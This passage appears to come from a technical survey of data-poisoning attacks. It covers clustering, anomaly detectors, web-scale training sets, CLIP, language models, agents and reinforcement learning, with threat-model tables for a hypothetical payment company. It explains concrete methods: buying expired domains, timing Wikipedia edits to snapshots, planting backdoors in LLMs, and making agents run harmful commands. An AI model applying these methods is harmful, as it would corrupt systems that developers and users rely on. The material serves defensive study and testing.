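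These results probably understate the damage an attacker with full knowledge could do to single-linkage clustering. In the experiments, the algorithm chose the cut-off that gave the closest match to the original clustering, but a real defender would not know the original clustering.

### Hiding inside a cluster

For obfuscation, Biggio and colleagues tried to hide 100 images of the digit 3 among the 6s. They moved each image a towards the nearest 6, d, to produce

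a′ = a + α(d − a), with α = min(1, d_max / ‖d − a‖)

The result blends the two images and differs from the original by at most d_max. When d_max was between about 3 and 4, the algorithm grouped the 3s and 6s together without changing how it grouped the other digits, as the attacker wanted. The altered images still looked much like 3s.

Moving the images further made the attack less successful. At the intermediate distances, some altered 3s connected the other 3s to the 6s. Once these moved too close to the 6s, the connection broke and some of the 3s separated again. Biggio and colleagues suggest that a cleverer attacker could disguise only a few points and let them connect the others, but they did not test this.

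### Do other clustering methods resist?

Single linkage is easy to attack because one pair of close points can join two groups. Biggio and colleagues expected methods based on averages, such as k-means, or on density estimates to resist poisoning better, though not necessarily obfuscation. A simple calculation supports this for averages. If a 1,000-point cluster absorbs five bridge points, each 10 units from its centre, the centre moves by only 50/1,005, or about 0.05 units.

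Later work weakened the case for the alternatives. Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020), in *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*, cite attacks on DBSCAN, a density-based method, and on complete linkage, which measures the distance between two groups by their farthest members. They also built an attack that needs no knowledge of the algorithm. The attacker changes some existing data, observes the new clusters, and adjusts the changes by trial and error, for 110 rounds in the main experiments. The attack reduced the clustering quality of every method tested: k-means++, spectral clustering, Ward's method (a form of hierarchical clustering) and combinations of several runs. It also worked when the attacker prepared it on a separate sample of similar data.

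But this attacker could alter up to 60% of one cluster in the test on pictures of clothes, which is much more than adding a few points. When Cinà and colleagues allowed changes to only one point, up to 24 points changed cluster under Ward's method and two to five under k-means++, though the two methods were tested on different data sets. K-means is therefore not immune, but the experiments do not show that a few points can wreck it the way they can wreck single linkage. A thief would also struggle to run 110 rounds of trial and error, because customers never see the payment company's clusters.

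### Dragging the centre of normal behaviour

A simple anomaly detector uses the average of past data as a centre and flags anything more than a distance r from it. Suppose the payment company runs a separate detector for each of 1,000 merchants, each starting with 1,000 past payments. Each detector adds every payment it doesn't flag to its average, while r stays fixed. A thief who owns one of these merchants wants its detector to accept a type of stolen-card payment that is currently too far from the centre.

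The thief's best move is to make a payment exactly r from the current centre, in the direction of the fraud. The detector would reject anything further away, and anything closer would move the centre less. The thief then repeats this from the new centre.

If the detector remembers everything, the k-th such payment is one of 1000 + k, so it moves the centre by r/(1000 + k). After i payments the total movement is

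r × [1/1001 + 1/1002 + … + 1/(1000 + i)] ≤ r ln(1 + i/1000)

To move the centre by 5r, the thief needs ln(1 + i/1000) ≥ 5, so i must be at least 1000 × (e⁵ − 1), or about 147,000. Each payment moves the centre less than the one before, because the thief's earlier payments add to the number of points being averaged.

Now suppose the detector keeps the total weight of its data at 1,000 payments, and each new payment replaces one at the mean. Each new payment then moves the centre by r/1000, so 5,000 are enough to move it by 5r.

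*Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) gives the same two formulas, and their longer paper, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012), proves both. Kloft and Laskov do not recommend unlimited memory as a defence, because a detector that keeps every point adapts too slowly when normal behaviour changes. Discarding a random old point gives the same result as the second formula on average. When the detector instead discarded the point most similar to the new one, the centre still moved at a steady rate in simulations, and with many features it moved faster than under the simple rule.

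Most attackers would need to move the centre far less than 5r. Kloft and Laskov measured 20 real attacks on web servers, which lay only 0.06r to 0.18r outside the boundary. For a movement of 0.18r, the formulas give 180 payments with limited memory and 197 with unlimited memory, so unlimited memory adds almost no protection against fraud that is only slightly unusual. On recorded web traffic, the attack moved the centre at about half the predicted speed, and the attacker had to replace up to 35% of the original data.

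### The attacker's share of new data

These calculations assume that every new payment comes from the thief. Payments from genuine customers pull the centre back towards its original position, and the pull gets stronger as the centre moves away. Let ν be the thief's share of new payments and D the distance the centre has moved, measured in multiples of r. With a memory of n payments, each new payment changes D on average by

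[ν − (1 − ν)D] / n

The movement stops when the two terms are equal, at D = ν/(1 − ν). With 5% of the payments, the thief can move the centre by an average of only 0.053r, however long the attack lasts. Moving it by 5r would take more than 83% of the payments.

This limit predicted the results well. For one attack on a web server, Kloft and Laskov calculated that the attacker needed 15.2% of the traffic. In their simulation, the attack failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%. The 20 attacks needed between about 5% and 15% of the traffic.

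The payment company's choice to model merchants separately therefore makes the attack easier. A thief is unlikely to make 15% of all payments, but could easily make 15% of those at a small shop, or all of them at a fake one. If the thief makes 20% of a merchant's payments, the formula predicts that the centre will have moved 0.18r after about 1,590 payments, about 320 of them the thief's.

The limit also assumes that the detector accepts every genuine payment. If the centre moves so far that the detector starts rejecting genuine payments, they pull the centre back less strongly. Kloft and Laskov propose returning to a safe earlier model when the share of genuine data that the detector rejects exceeds a threshold α. With ν = 5% and α = 1%, the centre can then move by at most 0.063r on average. To apply this rule, the company has to investigate the alarms to find out which rejected payments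 were genuine.

### Poisoning network-traffic detectors

Attackers can also change how much variation a detector treats as normal. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied a detector that uses principal component analysis (PCA) to monitor internet backbone networks. PCA finds the few directions in which the traffic varies most. The detector treats variation in those directions as normal and raises an alarm when too much of the traffic doesn't fit them.

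An attacker who plans to flood a victim with traffic along one route first adds bursts of extra traffic, called chaff, to that route during the training week. This increases the variation there, so PCA turns one of its "normal" directions towards the route, and the later flood no longer stands out.

Rubinstein and colleagues tested this on data from Abilene, a US research network. An attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, could raise the share of missed attacks to 38% by adding 10% to the average traffic on the links. They call this attacker unrealistic and use it to find the limits of the method. Their earlier abstract, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), covers a more plausible attacker, who sees only the traffic where the chaff enters and adds more when traffic is heavy. The same 10% increase raised the share of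 missed attacks from 4% to 24%.

A patient attacker needs less chaff at a time. In the "Boiling Frog" attack, the attacker increases the chaff slowly from week to week. Before retraining, the detector discards anything it flags, but the chaff it accepts each week makes the next week's larger amount look normal. According to the 2008 abstract, weekly increases of 5% gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks.

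The defence, also called ANTIDOTE, replaces the usual measure of variation with one based on medians. The values 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, for example, have a standard deviation of about 1.6 and a median distance from the median of 1. If an attacker changes the 12 to 100, the standard deviation rises to about 40, but the median distance is still 1. Rubinstein and colleagues also set the alarm threshold using medians, and report that the defence greatly reduced evasion and lowered accuracy only slightly when there was no attack. But a median protects only against a minority of bad values, so it would not help with a merchant whose payments nearly all come from the thief.

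### Measuring the damage without labels

Without held-out labels, the company cannot directly count the fraud that its anomaly detector misses. A missed fraud looks like any other accepted payment, and nobody investigates it. Successful poisoning may reduce the number of alarms, which could look like a month with little fraud.

Researchers get around this problem in ways that a company can only partly copy. Biggio and colleagues compared each poisoned clustering with the original one, but a company whose data already contains the attacker's points has no clean version. Rubinstein and colleagues inserted artificial floods into their test data, one for each of 144 routes at each of 2,016 times. The company could also insert simulated fraud, but this would test detection of only the types of fraud its engineers thought of.

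Watching for changes in the model is not enough to detect poisoning, because normal behaviour changes too. Rubinstein and colleagues had six months of real Abilene data, but the traffic varied so much that the PCA detector worked inconsistently from week to week even without an attack. They therefore tested the Boiling Frog attack on simulated traffic with stable weekly patterns. They point out that a detector learning from changing data cannot distinguish harmless drift from poisoning. For example, a shop that starts selling televisions and a thief who slowly raises payment amounts could move the centre of the normal data in the same way.

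The dissertation *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates the minimum number of poisoned points that an unknown attack would need against three detection methods, including DBSCAN, and checks the estimates against known anomalies in standard test data. Such an estimate could help the company fill in the attack budget before an attack happens, but it does not show whether one is under way.

The payment company could check this detector against some labels it has but does not use for training. It can keep a set of confirmed frauds out of training and run them through each night's model. It can also keep an old copy of the detector and investigate a sample of the payments that the old copy flags and the new one accepts. Disputes can also reveal missed fraud, but more slowly.

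### The threat-model entry for the anomaly detector

The budget assumes fraud that starts 0.18r outside the boundary. That distance comes from web attacks, so the company should replace it with one measured on its own confirmed frauds.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Signal | The pattern of 1,000,000 unlabelled payments, 1,000 for each merchant |
| Who can change it | A thief who owns a merchant account and several cards, and who can guess which features the detector uses |
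| Attack budget | About 180 payments if the thief makes all the new payments at that merchant, or about 320 with a 20% share; with less than about 15%, the attack should fail. The merchant accounts for 0.1% of the company's data |
| Attacker's goal | Integrity: one type of stolen-card payment at that merchant passes as normal |
| Visible symptom | The merchant's centre moves steadily in one direction, and the new model accepts payments that an old copy flags; the number of alarms may not rise |
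| Test | In copies of the data, add 50, 180, 320 and 1,000 simulated payments that move towards a confirmed type of fraud, mixed with different shares of genuine payments. Retrain after each night's payments, and measure how much of that fraud passes. Compare the results with merchants whose business really changed, to see whether a drift alarm can tell them apart |

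## Self-supervised pretraining: attacks through web data

The thief in the previous section had to make payments through the company to mislead the anomaly detector. A model pre-trained on the web also learns from people who have no dealings with its owner. Whoever publishes a page supplies both the training example and its target, such as the next word or the caption beside a picture. The training sets contain billions of items, too many to check by hand.

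The payment company might download a large pre-trained model, since it would probably not train one itself. It could then fine-tune the model to read dispute letters and merchants' descriptions of their sales. If the web data used in pre-training had introduced a backdoor, the fine-tuned model could still contain it.

### Getting planted data into the collection

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways for an outsider with little money to do so.

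Publishers of large image datasets usually release a list of web addresses and captions, because storage costs and copyright make it hard to distribute the images themselves. Each user then downloads the images from those addresses. If the owner of a web domain lets it expire, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. At 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images. New lists are also vulnerable, because domains can expire while a list is being compiled. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it came out in August 2022, an attacker could have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

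The researchers bought some of these domains and served only error messages from them. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two collections for signs of a past attack and found none.

The other attack uses Wikipedia, which supplies text for many language models. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on official copies of the site, which Wikipedia makes twice a month, copying articles in a predictable order. An attacker can edit an article shortly before it is copied, and the copy keeps the false text even if an editor soon removes it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues could predict when most articles would be copied to within about 30 minutes. Without making any edits themselves, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the English Wikipedia this way, though they added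 that bans and limits on editing would probably keep the real figure lower.

Both weaknesses have partial remedies. The publisher of a picture list can include a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and users can discard pictures that don't match. Six of the ten collections in the study adopted this. However, websites often resize or re-encode their pictures for harmless reasons, which also changes the hash. Of the 2.9 million pictures still online from one 2018 collection, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would discard about 60% of them. Wikipedia could hold each copy back for a day and apply its editors' corrections before releasing it. This would catch an estimated 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% after five minutes. Ordinary web pages are harder to protect because there is no trusted original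 to compare them with.

### Planted comments and data filters

Developers filter web pages before training, so planted text may never reach the model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often it would. They considered an attacker who uses software to post comments on large numbers of websites. To avoid harming real sites, they took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, replaced existing comments with planted ones, and processed the pages with the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training set. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

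P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13% of attempts on randomly chosen pages would therefore succeed. Even that small share of Common Crawl contains more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3 (0.067%).

The estimate is probably too high for a simple spammer. Only about 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account, and the simulation could not detect spam protection on the websites' own servers. Other developers' filters may be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's.

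Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, and whether planted text survives this depends on what it looks like. When Graf and colleagues tried this, a planted claim that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, but strings of random characters survived in only 1.2%. They also tested online advertisements as a way to plant text, but this failed because the text of the advertisements did not appear in the archived pages.

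### Image-text models: steering an embedding

CLIP, a widely used type of image-text model, learns from pictures and their captions. One network, f, turns a picture x into a list of numbers called an embedding, and another, g, does the same for a caption t. Training brings the embeddings of a matching picture and caption together and pushes mismatched ones apart. For a batch of N pairs, the picture half of this contrastive loss is

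−(1/N) Σⱼ log [ exp(s(xⱼ, tⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(xⱼ, tₖ)/τ) ]

Here s(x, t) is the similarity between f(x) and g(t), and τ is a learned scaling factor. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption among the N in the batch. The caption half of the loss works the same way, except that the model matches each caption to a picture.

The finished model can classify pictures without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. It compares a picture's embedding with those of sentences such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and selects the closest.

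An attacker might want a model to classify a particular picture of a dog as a basketball. In supervised learning, the attacker could plant the picture with the label "basketball", and the model could fit that example only by changing its answer for the picture. An image-text model trains on captions instead of labels, so the attacker could plant the picture with the caption "a kid playing with a basketball". Training can then reduce the loss by moving the picture's embedding towards the caption's, as the attacker wants. But it can also reduce the loss by moving the caption's embedding towards the picture's, in which case the model still classifies the picture as a dog.

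Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, got around this by planting the same picture several times with different captions about basketball. Training can move the embedding of one picture more easily than the embeddings of all the captions. With three planted pairs among 3 million, the model gave the picture the attacker's label, out of 1,000 possible labels, 40% of the time. With 15 planted pairs among 15 million, it did so 20% of the time.

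The researchers built a backdoor in a similar way, by adding a small patch to many different pictures and giving them captions about the target class. With about 300 planted pairs, or 0.01% of the data, the patch worked on 50% of attempts. Neither attack caused a statistically significant drop in the models' normal accuracy. The backdoor did not always carry over when the researchers trained a separate classifier on the model's embeddings, so a company that uses a pre-trained model this way should test both the original model and its own classifier.

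Carlini and Terzis assumed that the attacker could write the captions, but somebody who buys an expired domain controls only the pictures. Carlini and colleagues showed that controlling the pictures can be enough. They chose image addresses in LAION-400M whose captions already mentioned the target class, and replaced the pictures in their own copy of the data. With 1,000 replacements, 0.00025% of the collection, the attack succeeded 60% of the time. The 60% figure is rough because it comes from ten target classes in a single trained model.

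Poisoned pairs can be easier to find here than in supervised learning. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found that they have unusually few close neighbours among the embeddings. One of the researchers' detectors measures this with a local outlier score:

score(q) = (1/k) Σ d(q)/d(o), over the k nearest neighbours o of q

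d(q) is the distance from q to its own k-th nearest neighbour. An ordinary picture scores about 1. If d is 0.6 for a suspicious picture and 0.2 for each of its neighbours, the picture scores 3. According to Huang and colleagues, detectors of this kind can clean a collection of 3 million pairs in 15 minutes on four graphics processors. In one such collection they found a backdoor that nobody seems to have planted, and a popular public model had already learned it.

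The method relies on poisoned pictures being unlike the rest. An attacker who knew about the method could try to choose pictures that resemble many others, much as Beta Poisoning hides its examples near the centre of a class.

### Language models: 250 documents at every size

Early work on poisoning language models assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The other half were models of the two smallest sizes, trained on half or double that amount of data. Each training set contained 100,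 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and the researchers trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents.

Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The attack aimed to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. When perplexity rose by 50, the text was visibly damaged.

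The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity after the trigger by more than 200 at every size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. An attack budget stated only as a share of training data, if calculated for one of these two models, would be wrong by a factor of more than 20 for the other.

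A possible reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the larger amount of clean data. The result also held when the researchers resumed pre-training an existing model of 6.9 billion parameters to teach it a second behaviour, switching from English to German.

However, making a model produce gibberish is an easy goal for an attacker. It could make the model useless on a chosen topic, but it does not make the model leak a password or approve a stolen card. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents.

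The same pattern held in fine-tuning. The attacker wanted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger phrase was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples required. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, switched to German more than 80% of the time after training on 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples is 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest.

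The number of poisoned examples required did, however, depend on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Changing it raised the number for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 20 to 90. The order of the examples also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean examples afterwards reduced the attack success rate almost to zero.

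To get 250 documents into a training set at the 0.13% inclusion rate from Graf and colleagues, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Nearly all of those pages have no comments, so an attacker who skipped them would need only about 6,300 comments on pages that the crawler collects. But the two studies are hard to combine, because the poisoned documents in the study by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words. Gibberish is also the kind of text that rewriting removes. Nobody has yet shown that 250 blog comments can plant a backdoor.

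### A theory of a different kind of damage

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, published in September 2026, do write the effect of poisoning as a function of its share, ε. They measure how much worse a poisoned model predicts clean text than an otherwise identical clean model:

Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε)/P_clean − 1 ≈ C εᵃ

P is perplexity on clean text, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. If training responds smoothly to poison and the clean model has reached its best possible parameters, a should be 2, because the poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and perplexity near its minimum rises with the square of that distance. In the actual training runs, however, a was not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the length of training.

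They explain this by saying that rare examples carry a lot of useful information. Limiting the influence of extreme examples during training loses some of this information, but allowing them more influence also lets in more poison. The researchers solve this trade-off exactly for a simplified form of regression, in which a number q is lower when extreme values are more common. The exponent a is q/(q + 2) if the number of examples per parameter stays fixed, and 2 − 2/q if examples vastly outnumber parameters. For q = 2, these are 0.5 and 1, so halving the poison would remove 29% or 50% of the damage, compared with 75% if a were 2. Halder and colleagues say that the further assumptions needed to apply this to language models remain to be established.

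The theory describes the loss of general quality, not whether a backdoor works, so it does not contradict the 250-document result. A backdoored model can predict clean text as well as a clean model does, in which case Δ is close to zero. The theory is therefore relevant to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything, but it can't be used to estimate how much poisoned data a backdoor requires.

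### Does the backdoor survive later training?

A pre-trained language model goes through several more stages before use, and these might remove the backdoor. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, call an attack persistent if it keeps affecting the model after further clean training, after defences, or on a different task.

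*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether backdoors persist in agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The attacker wanted the agent to run a particular harmful command whenever a trigger appeared. The researchers pre-trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then trained the models further on clean data only, using fine-tuning on example conversations, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

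They compared two kinds of poisoned documents. One set contained sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger as the attacker wanted. The other contained ordinary-looking documents on many subjects that stated the connection between trigger and action as a fact. They also compared two triggers. The first was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The second was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request, in this case file paths containing a certain company's name.

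The documents that stated a fact worked much better than the sample conversations. For the largest model and the ordinary trigger, they succeeded on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations later in training can replace a learned response but do not correct false information the model has learned. False statements in ordinary prose would also be harder for defenders to find than planted conversations, which they could search for by format.

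The table gives the success rates for the stated-fact documents after all the later training.

| Model size | Ordinary-text trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These rates count a prompt as a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. The chance on a single attempt is lower. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, 92.7% would correspond to about 8% per attempt and 10.5% to about 0.35%. This measure is reasonable for an attacker who needs to succeed only once against a widely used agent, but the rates are not directly comparable with single-attempt rates in other studies.

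Normal testing would not reveal the backdoor, because the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests and ran the command in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger.

Hu and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues as further evidence that poison survives later training, but that study's own test suggests otherwise. Souly and colleagues planted the German-switching backdoor in a pre-trained model, then fine-tuned the model to answer German questions in English, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero. This fine-tuning directly opposed the planted behaviour, whereas the clean training in the agent experiment taught general skills and did not include the trigger or the command. Later training may therefore remove a backdoor when it happens to target the same behaviour, but a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor cannot count on that happening.

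### What carries over to frontier models

The largest model that any of these researchers pre-trained had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. At the same 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 500 billion parameters would train on 10 trillion tokens, nearly 40 times as many.

The safest conclusion is that a huge training set gives little protection by itself. The gibberish backdoor required about the same number of documents even when the amount of training data grew more than 40-fold, and nothing in the results suggests that this number would suddenly rise.

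The figure of 250 documents is much less likely to carry over. In the agent experiment, 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts with the rare string and the largest model. With 2,500 documents, ten times as many as the gibberish attack needed, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts, and with 50,000 it did so on 0.8%. Each result comes from a single training run, and the lower rate for the larger amount is probably noise. The results show that a small number of poisoned documents can still have an effect after later training, but not how many a reliable attack would need.

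It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable after later training. Attack success rose with model size in the agent experiment, but Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they planted comments favouring one brand over another. Poisoning 0.1% of the training tokens raised the preference for the attacker's brand by about 19 percentage points in both their smallest and largest pre-trained models. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points of this increase remained in the smallest model (65 million parameters) and 2.6 points in the largest (1.3 billion).

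The experiments differ in too many ways to settle the question. The agent experiment planted a command tied to a trigger, while the brand experiment planted a general preference. The agent experiment also gave every model the same 100 billion tokens, whereas the brand experiment gave larger models more data and so more poisoned text. Neither included the extra stage that many developers now add after pre-training, in which the model trains on a larger share of high-quality data. The agent experiment also did not test a backdoor that adapts to its surroundings, such as one that adds a different security flaw to each program it edits.

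### Memorised text

Pre-training also creates a confidentiality risk, even without planted data. A large model can memorise passages from its training text and repeat them, so a stranger who enters the right prompt could obtain a phone number from an obscure web page. If the payment company continued pre-training a model on its customers' dispute letters, an attacker could recover their contents too, using the extraction attacks covered in a later section.

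### The threat-model entry for a downloaded language model

The payment company must list the model's supplier as a writer, along with the people who publish web pages. Fendley and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, in which the victim trains the model, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training and hands over the trained model. A company that downloads a model is exposed to both.

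The company cannot afford to repeat the pre-training, but it can briefly continue it on a copy of the model to add a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues did with their German-switching backdoor. This shows how easily a new backdoor would survive the company's own fine-tuning, but not whether the downloaded model already contains one, because the company does not know which trigger to try.

| Field | Entry |
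|---|---|
| Signal | The next word in web text, then the company's own labels during fine-tuning |
| Who can change it | Anyone who can publish or comment on pages that the developer collects; buyers of expired domains; the supplier of the model |
| Attack budget | 250 to 500,000 documents; in the published experiments, 0.00016% to 0.1% of the training tokens. A dishonest supplier has no such limit |
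| Attacker's goal | Integrity: the model treats a payment as legitimate when the merchant's description contains a certain ordinary phrase |
| Visible symptom | Missed frauds share a phrase; accuracy on normal tests does not change |
| Test | Continue pre-training copies of the model on web text that includes 0, 250, 2,500 or 25,000 documents linking a harmless test phrase with honest merchants. Fine-tune each copy as usual, and measure how much known fraud passes with and without the phrase |

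## Reinforcement learning: tampering with rewards and environments during training

The attacks in the earlier sections mostly work by changing a dataset. A reinforcement learning agent produces much of its own training data, because its actions affect what it observes next. An attacker who alters one part of its training can therefore indirectly change other data the agent learns from.

### Where an outsider can interfere

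The training loop has five places where an outsider can interfere:

```
environment (4) → observation (1) → agent → action (2) → environment (4) → reward (3) → agent
observations, actions and rewards → stored log (5) → later training
```

| Place | What the outsider changes | Example for the fraud agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Observation | What the agent sees | A supplier of device data sends false locations |
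| 2. Action | What happens after the agent has chosen | A payment processor approves a payment that the agent declined, so the agent links the outcome to the wrong action |
| 3. Reward | The score for an action | A cardholder disputes an honest payment |
| 4. Dynamics | What each action leads to | The builder of a simulation makes thieves give up after one declined payment |
| 5. Logged data | Stored observations, actions and rewards | A database contractor edits last year's records |

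*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) both divide attacks by what the attacker poisons (rewards, actions or dynamics) and by setting, such as logged data, several agents learning together, or an attacker who does not know the dynamics.

*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead groups rewards and dynamics under "environment poisoning" and adds a category for hostile agents that interact with the victim. The payment company should keep rewards and dynamics separate, because cardholders influence the rewards while the builder of the simulation controls the dynamics. It should also list hostile agents, since thieves are part of the fraud agent's environment. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies attackers who influence an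 agent's training only through another agent's behaviour.

The categories overlap. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) describes three ways to mislead an agent about the dynamics: changing a setting in the simulator, replacing the dynamics, or altering the agent's observations. It presents the last as the easiest.

### A two-state example

Suppose an agent starts in state A. There, "stay" pays 1 and keeps it in A, while "go" pays 0 and moves it to state B. B pays 0.5 at every step, and the agent never leaves. With a discount γ of 0.9, a reward of r at every step is worth

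r + 0.9r + 0.81r + … = r/(1 − 0.9) = 10r

Staying forever is therefore worth 10. Going is worth 0 + 0.9 × (10 × 0.5) = 4.5, because the rewards from B start one step later. The agent should stay. An attacker who wants it to go has to close a gap of 5.5, and can do so in any of these ways:

- **Raise the reward for "go" by x.** Going is then worth 4.5 + x, which is more than 10 if x > 5.5.
- **Raise every reward in B by y.** Going is then worth 0.9 × 10 × (0.5 + y) = 4.5 + 9y, which is more than 10 if y > 5.5/9, or about 0.61.
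- **Lower every reward for "stay" by z.** Staying is then worth 10 − 10z, which is less than 4.5 if z > 0.55.

The agent makes its only choice in A, but the attacker can reverse that choice by changing rewards only in B. An engineer who checked the rewards for "stay" and "go" would find nothing wrong. The changes in B are also harder to notice than a single reward of 5.5 in an environment where rewards normally range from 0 to 1.

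To raise the rewards in B, the attacker must alter every reward the agent receives there for as long as training lasts. Lowering the rewards for "stay" takes fewer changes as training goes on, because an agent that has learned to go rarely stays.

### What it costs to poison rewards

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, study agents that learn from a log. They prove that an attacker who can edit the logged rewards can make the agent learn any policy, if the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state-action pair and the log contains every pair. They assume that the attacker can read the log and knows how the agent learns from it.

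If the attacker spreads the changes out to keep the largest one small, its size lies between two bounds:

(1 − γ)G/2 ≤ largest change ≤ (1 + γ)G/2

G is the largest gap in value between the best action in a state and the action the attacker wants, plus a small margin. In the two-state example, G is 5.5 without the margin, so the bounds are 0.275 and 5.225. The lower bound is the right one. If the attacker subtracts 0.275 from every reward for "stay" and adds 0.275 to the reward for "go" and to every reward in B, both actions are worth 7.25, and any larger change makes "go" better.

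Small changes to rewards can have large effects. Ma and colleagues trained a controller for a simulated vehicle on 400 logged steps, then altered the rewards so that the vehicle drove to a different destination. The changes had a Euclidean norm of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards.

This controller could learn only policies of a particular linear form, so the attacker had to choose a target policy of that form. The proof that any target policy is possible does not cover such systems. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) examines when attacks are feasible in linear decision processes, where rewards and dynamics depend on a shared set of features.

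### Attackers who watch the agent learn

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who can alter each reward by at most Δ while the agent is learning. For Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, they prove that the attack must fail if Δ is below one threshold and can succeed if Δ is above another. In a two-state example, these thresholds are 0.275 and 5.225.

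They also compared two kinds of attacker. A non-adaptive attacker replaces the reward function with a fixed false one. An adaptive attacker can see the agent's current estimates, so it can lure the agent to the target states and then change what it learns there. When there are only a few target states, an adaptive attack can take time polynomial in the number of states, while a non-adaptive attack may take exponential time.

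On a chain of five states, the agent departed from the attacker's target policy for an average of 9,430 steps out of 100,000 under a non-adaptive attack and about 30 under an adaptive one. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of adapting, because the non-adaptive attacker could change each reward by only 0.2, while the adaptive attacker could change it by 1, as much as the reward for reaching the goal. When Zhang and colleagues limited both attackers to 0.1, the adaptive attacks did no better than the non-adaptive ones.

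A contractor who runs the training could use the faster method, but a cardholder who files false disputes would have to use the slower one because they cannot see the fraud agent's estimates.

### Changing what actions lead to

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, compared poisoning rewards with poisoning dynamics. Their attacker knows the environment but not the agent's learning algorithm, and the agent maximises its average reward per step. To discourage an action a in state s, the attacker lowers its reward by

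χ(s, a) = max(0, (ρ′ − ρ + ε)/μ(s))

Here ρ is the average reward under the attacker's policy, and ρ′ is the average if the agent follows that policy except for choosing a in s. μ(s) is the share of time the agent would then spend in s, and ε is a safety margin. Suppose choosing a would raise the average from 0.50 to 0.52, and the agent would spend 10% of its time in s. The attacker has to lower the reward for a in s by 0.2, plus 0.1 for every 0.01 of margin. Discouraging an action in a rarely visited state takes a larger change.

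This attack is always possible, and it never changes the rewards for the actions the attacker wants. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that if the agent makes fewer and fewer mistakes over time, the average amount by which the attacker changes the reward per step falls towards zero.

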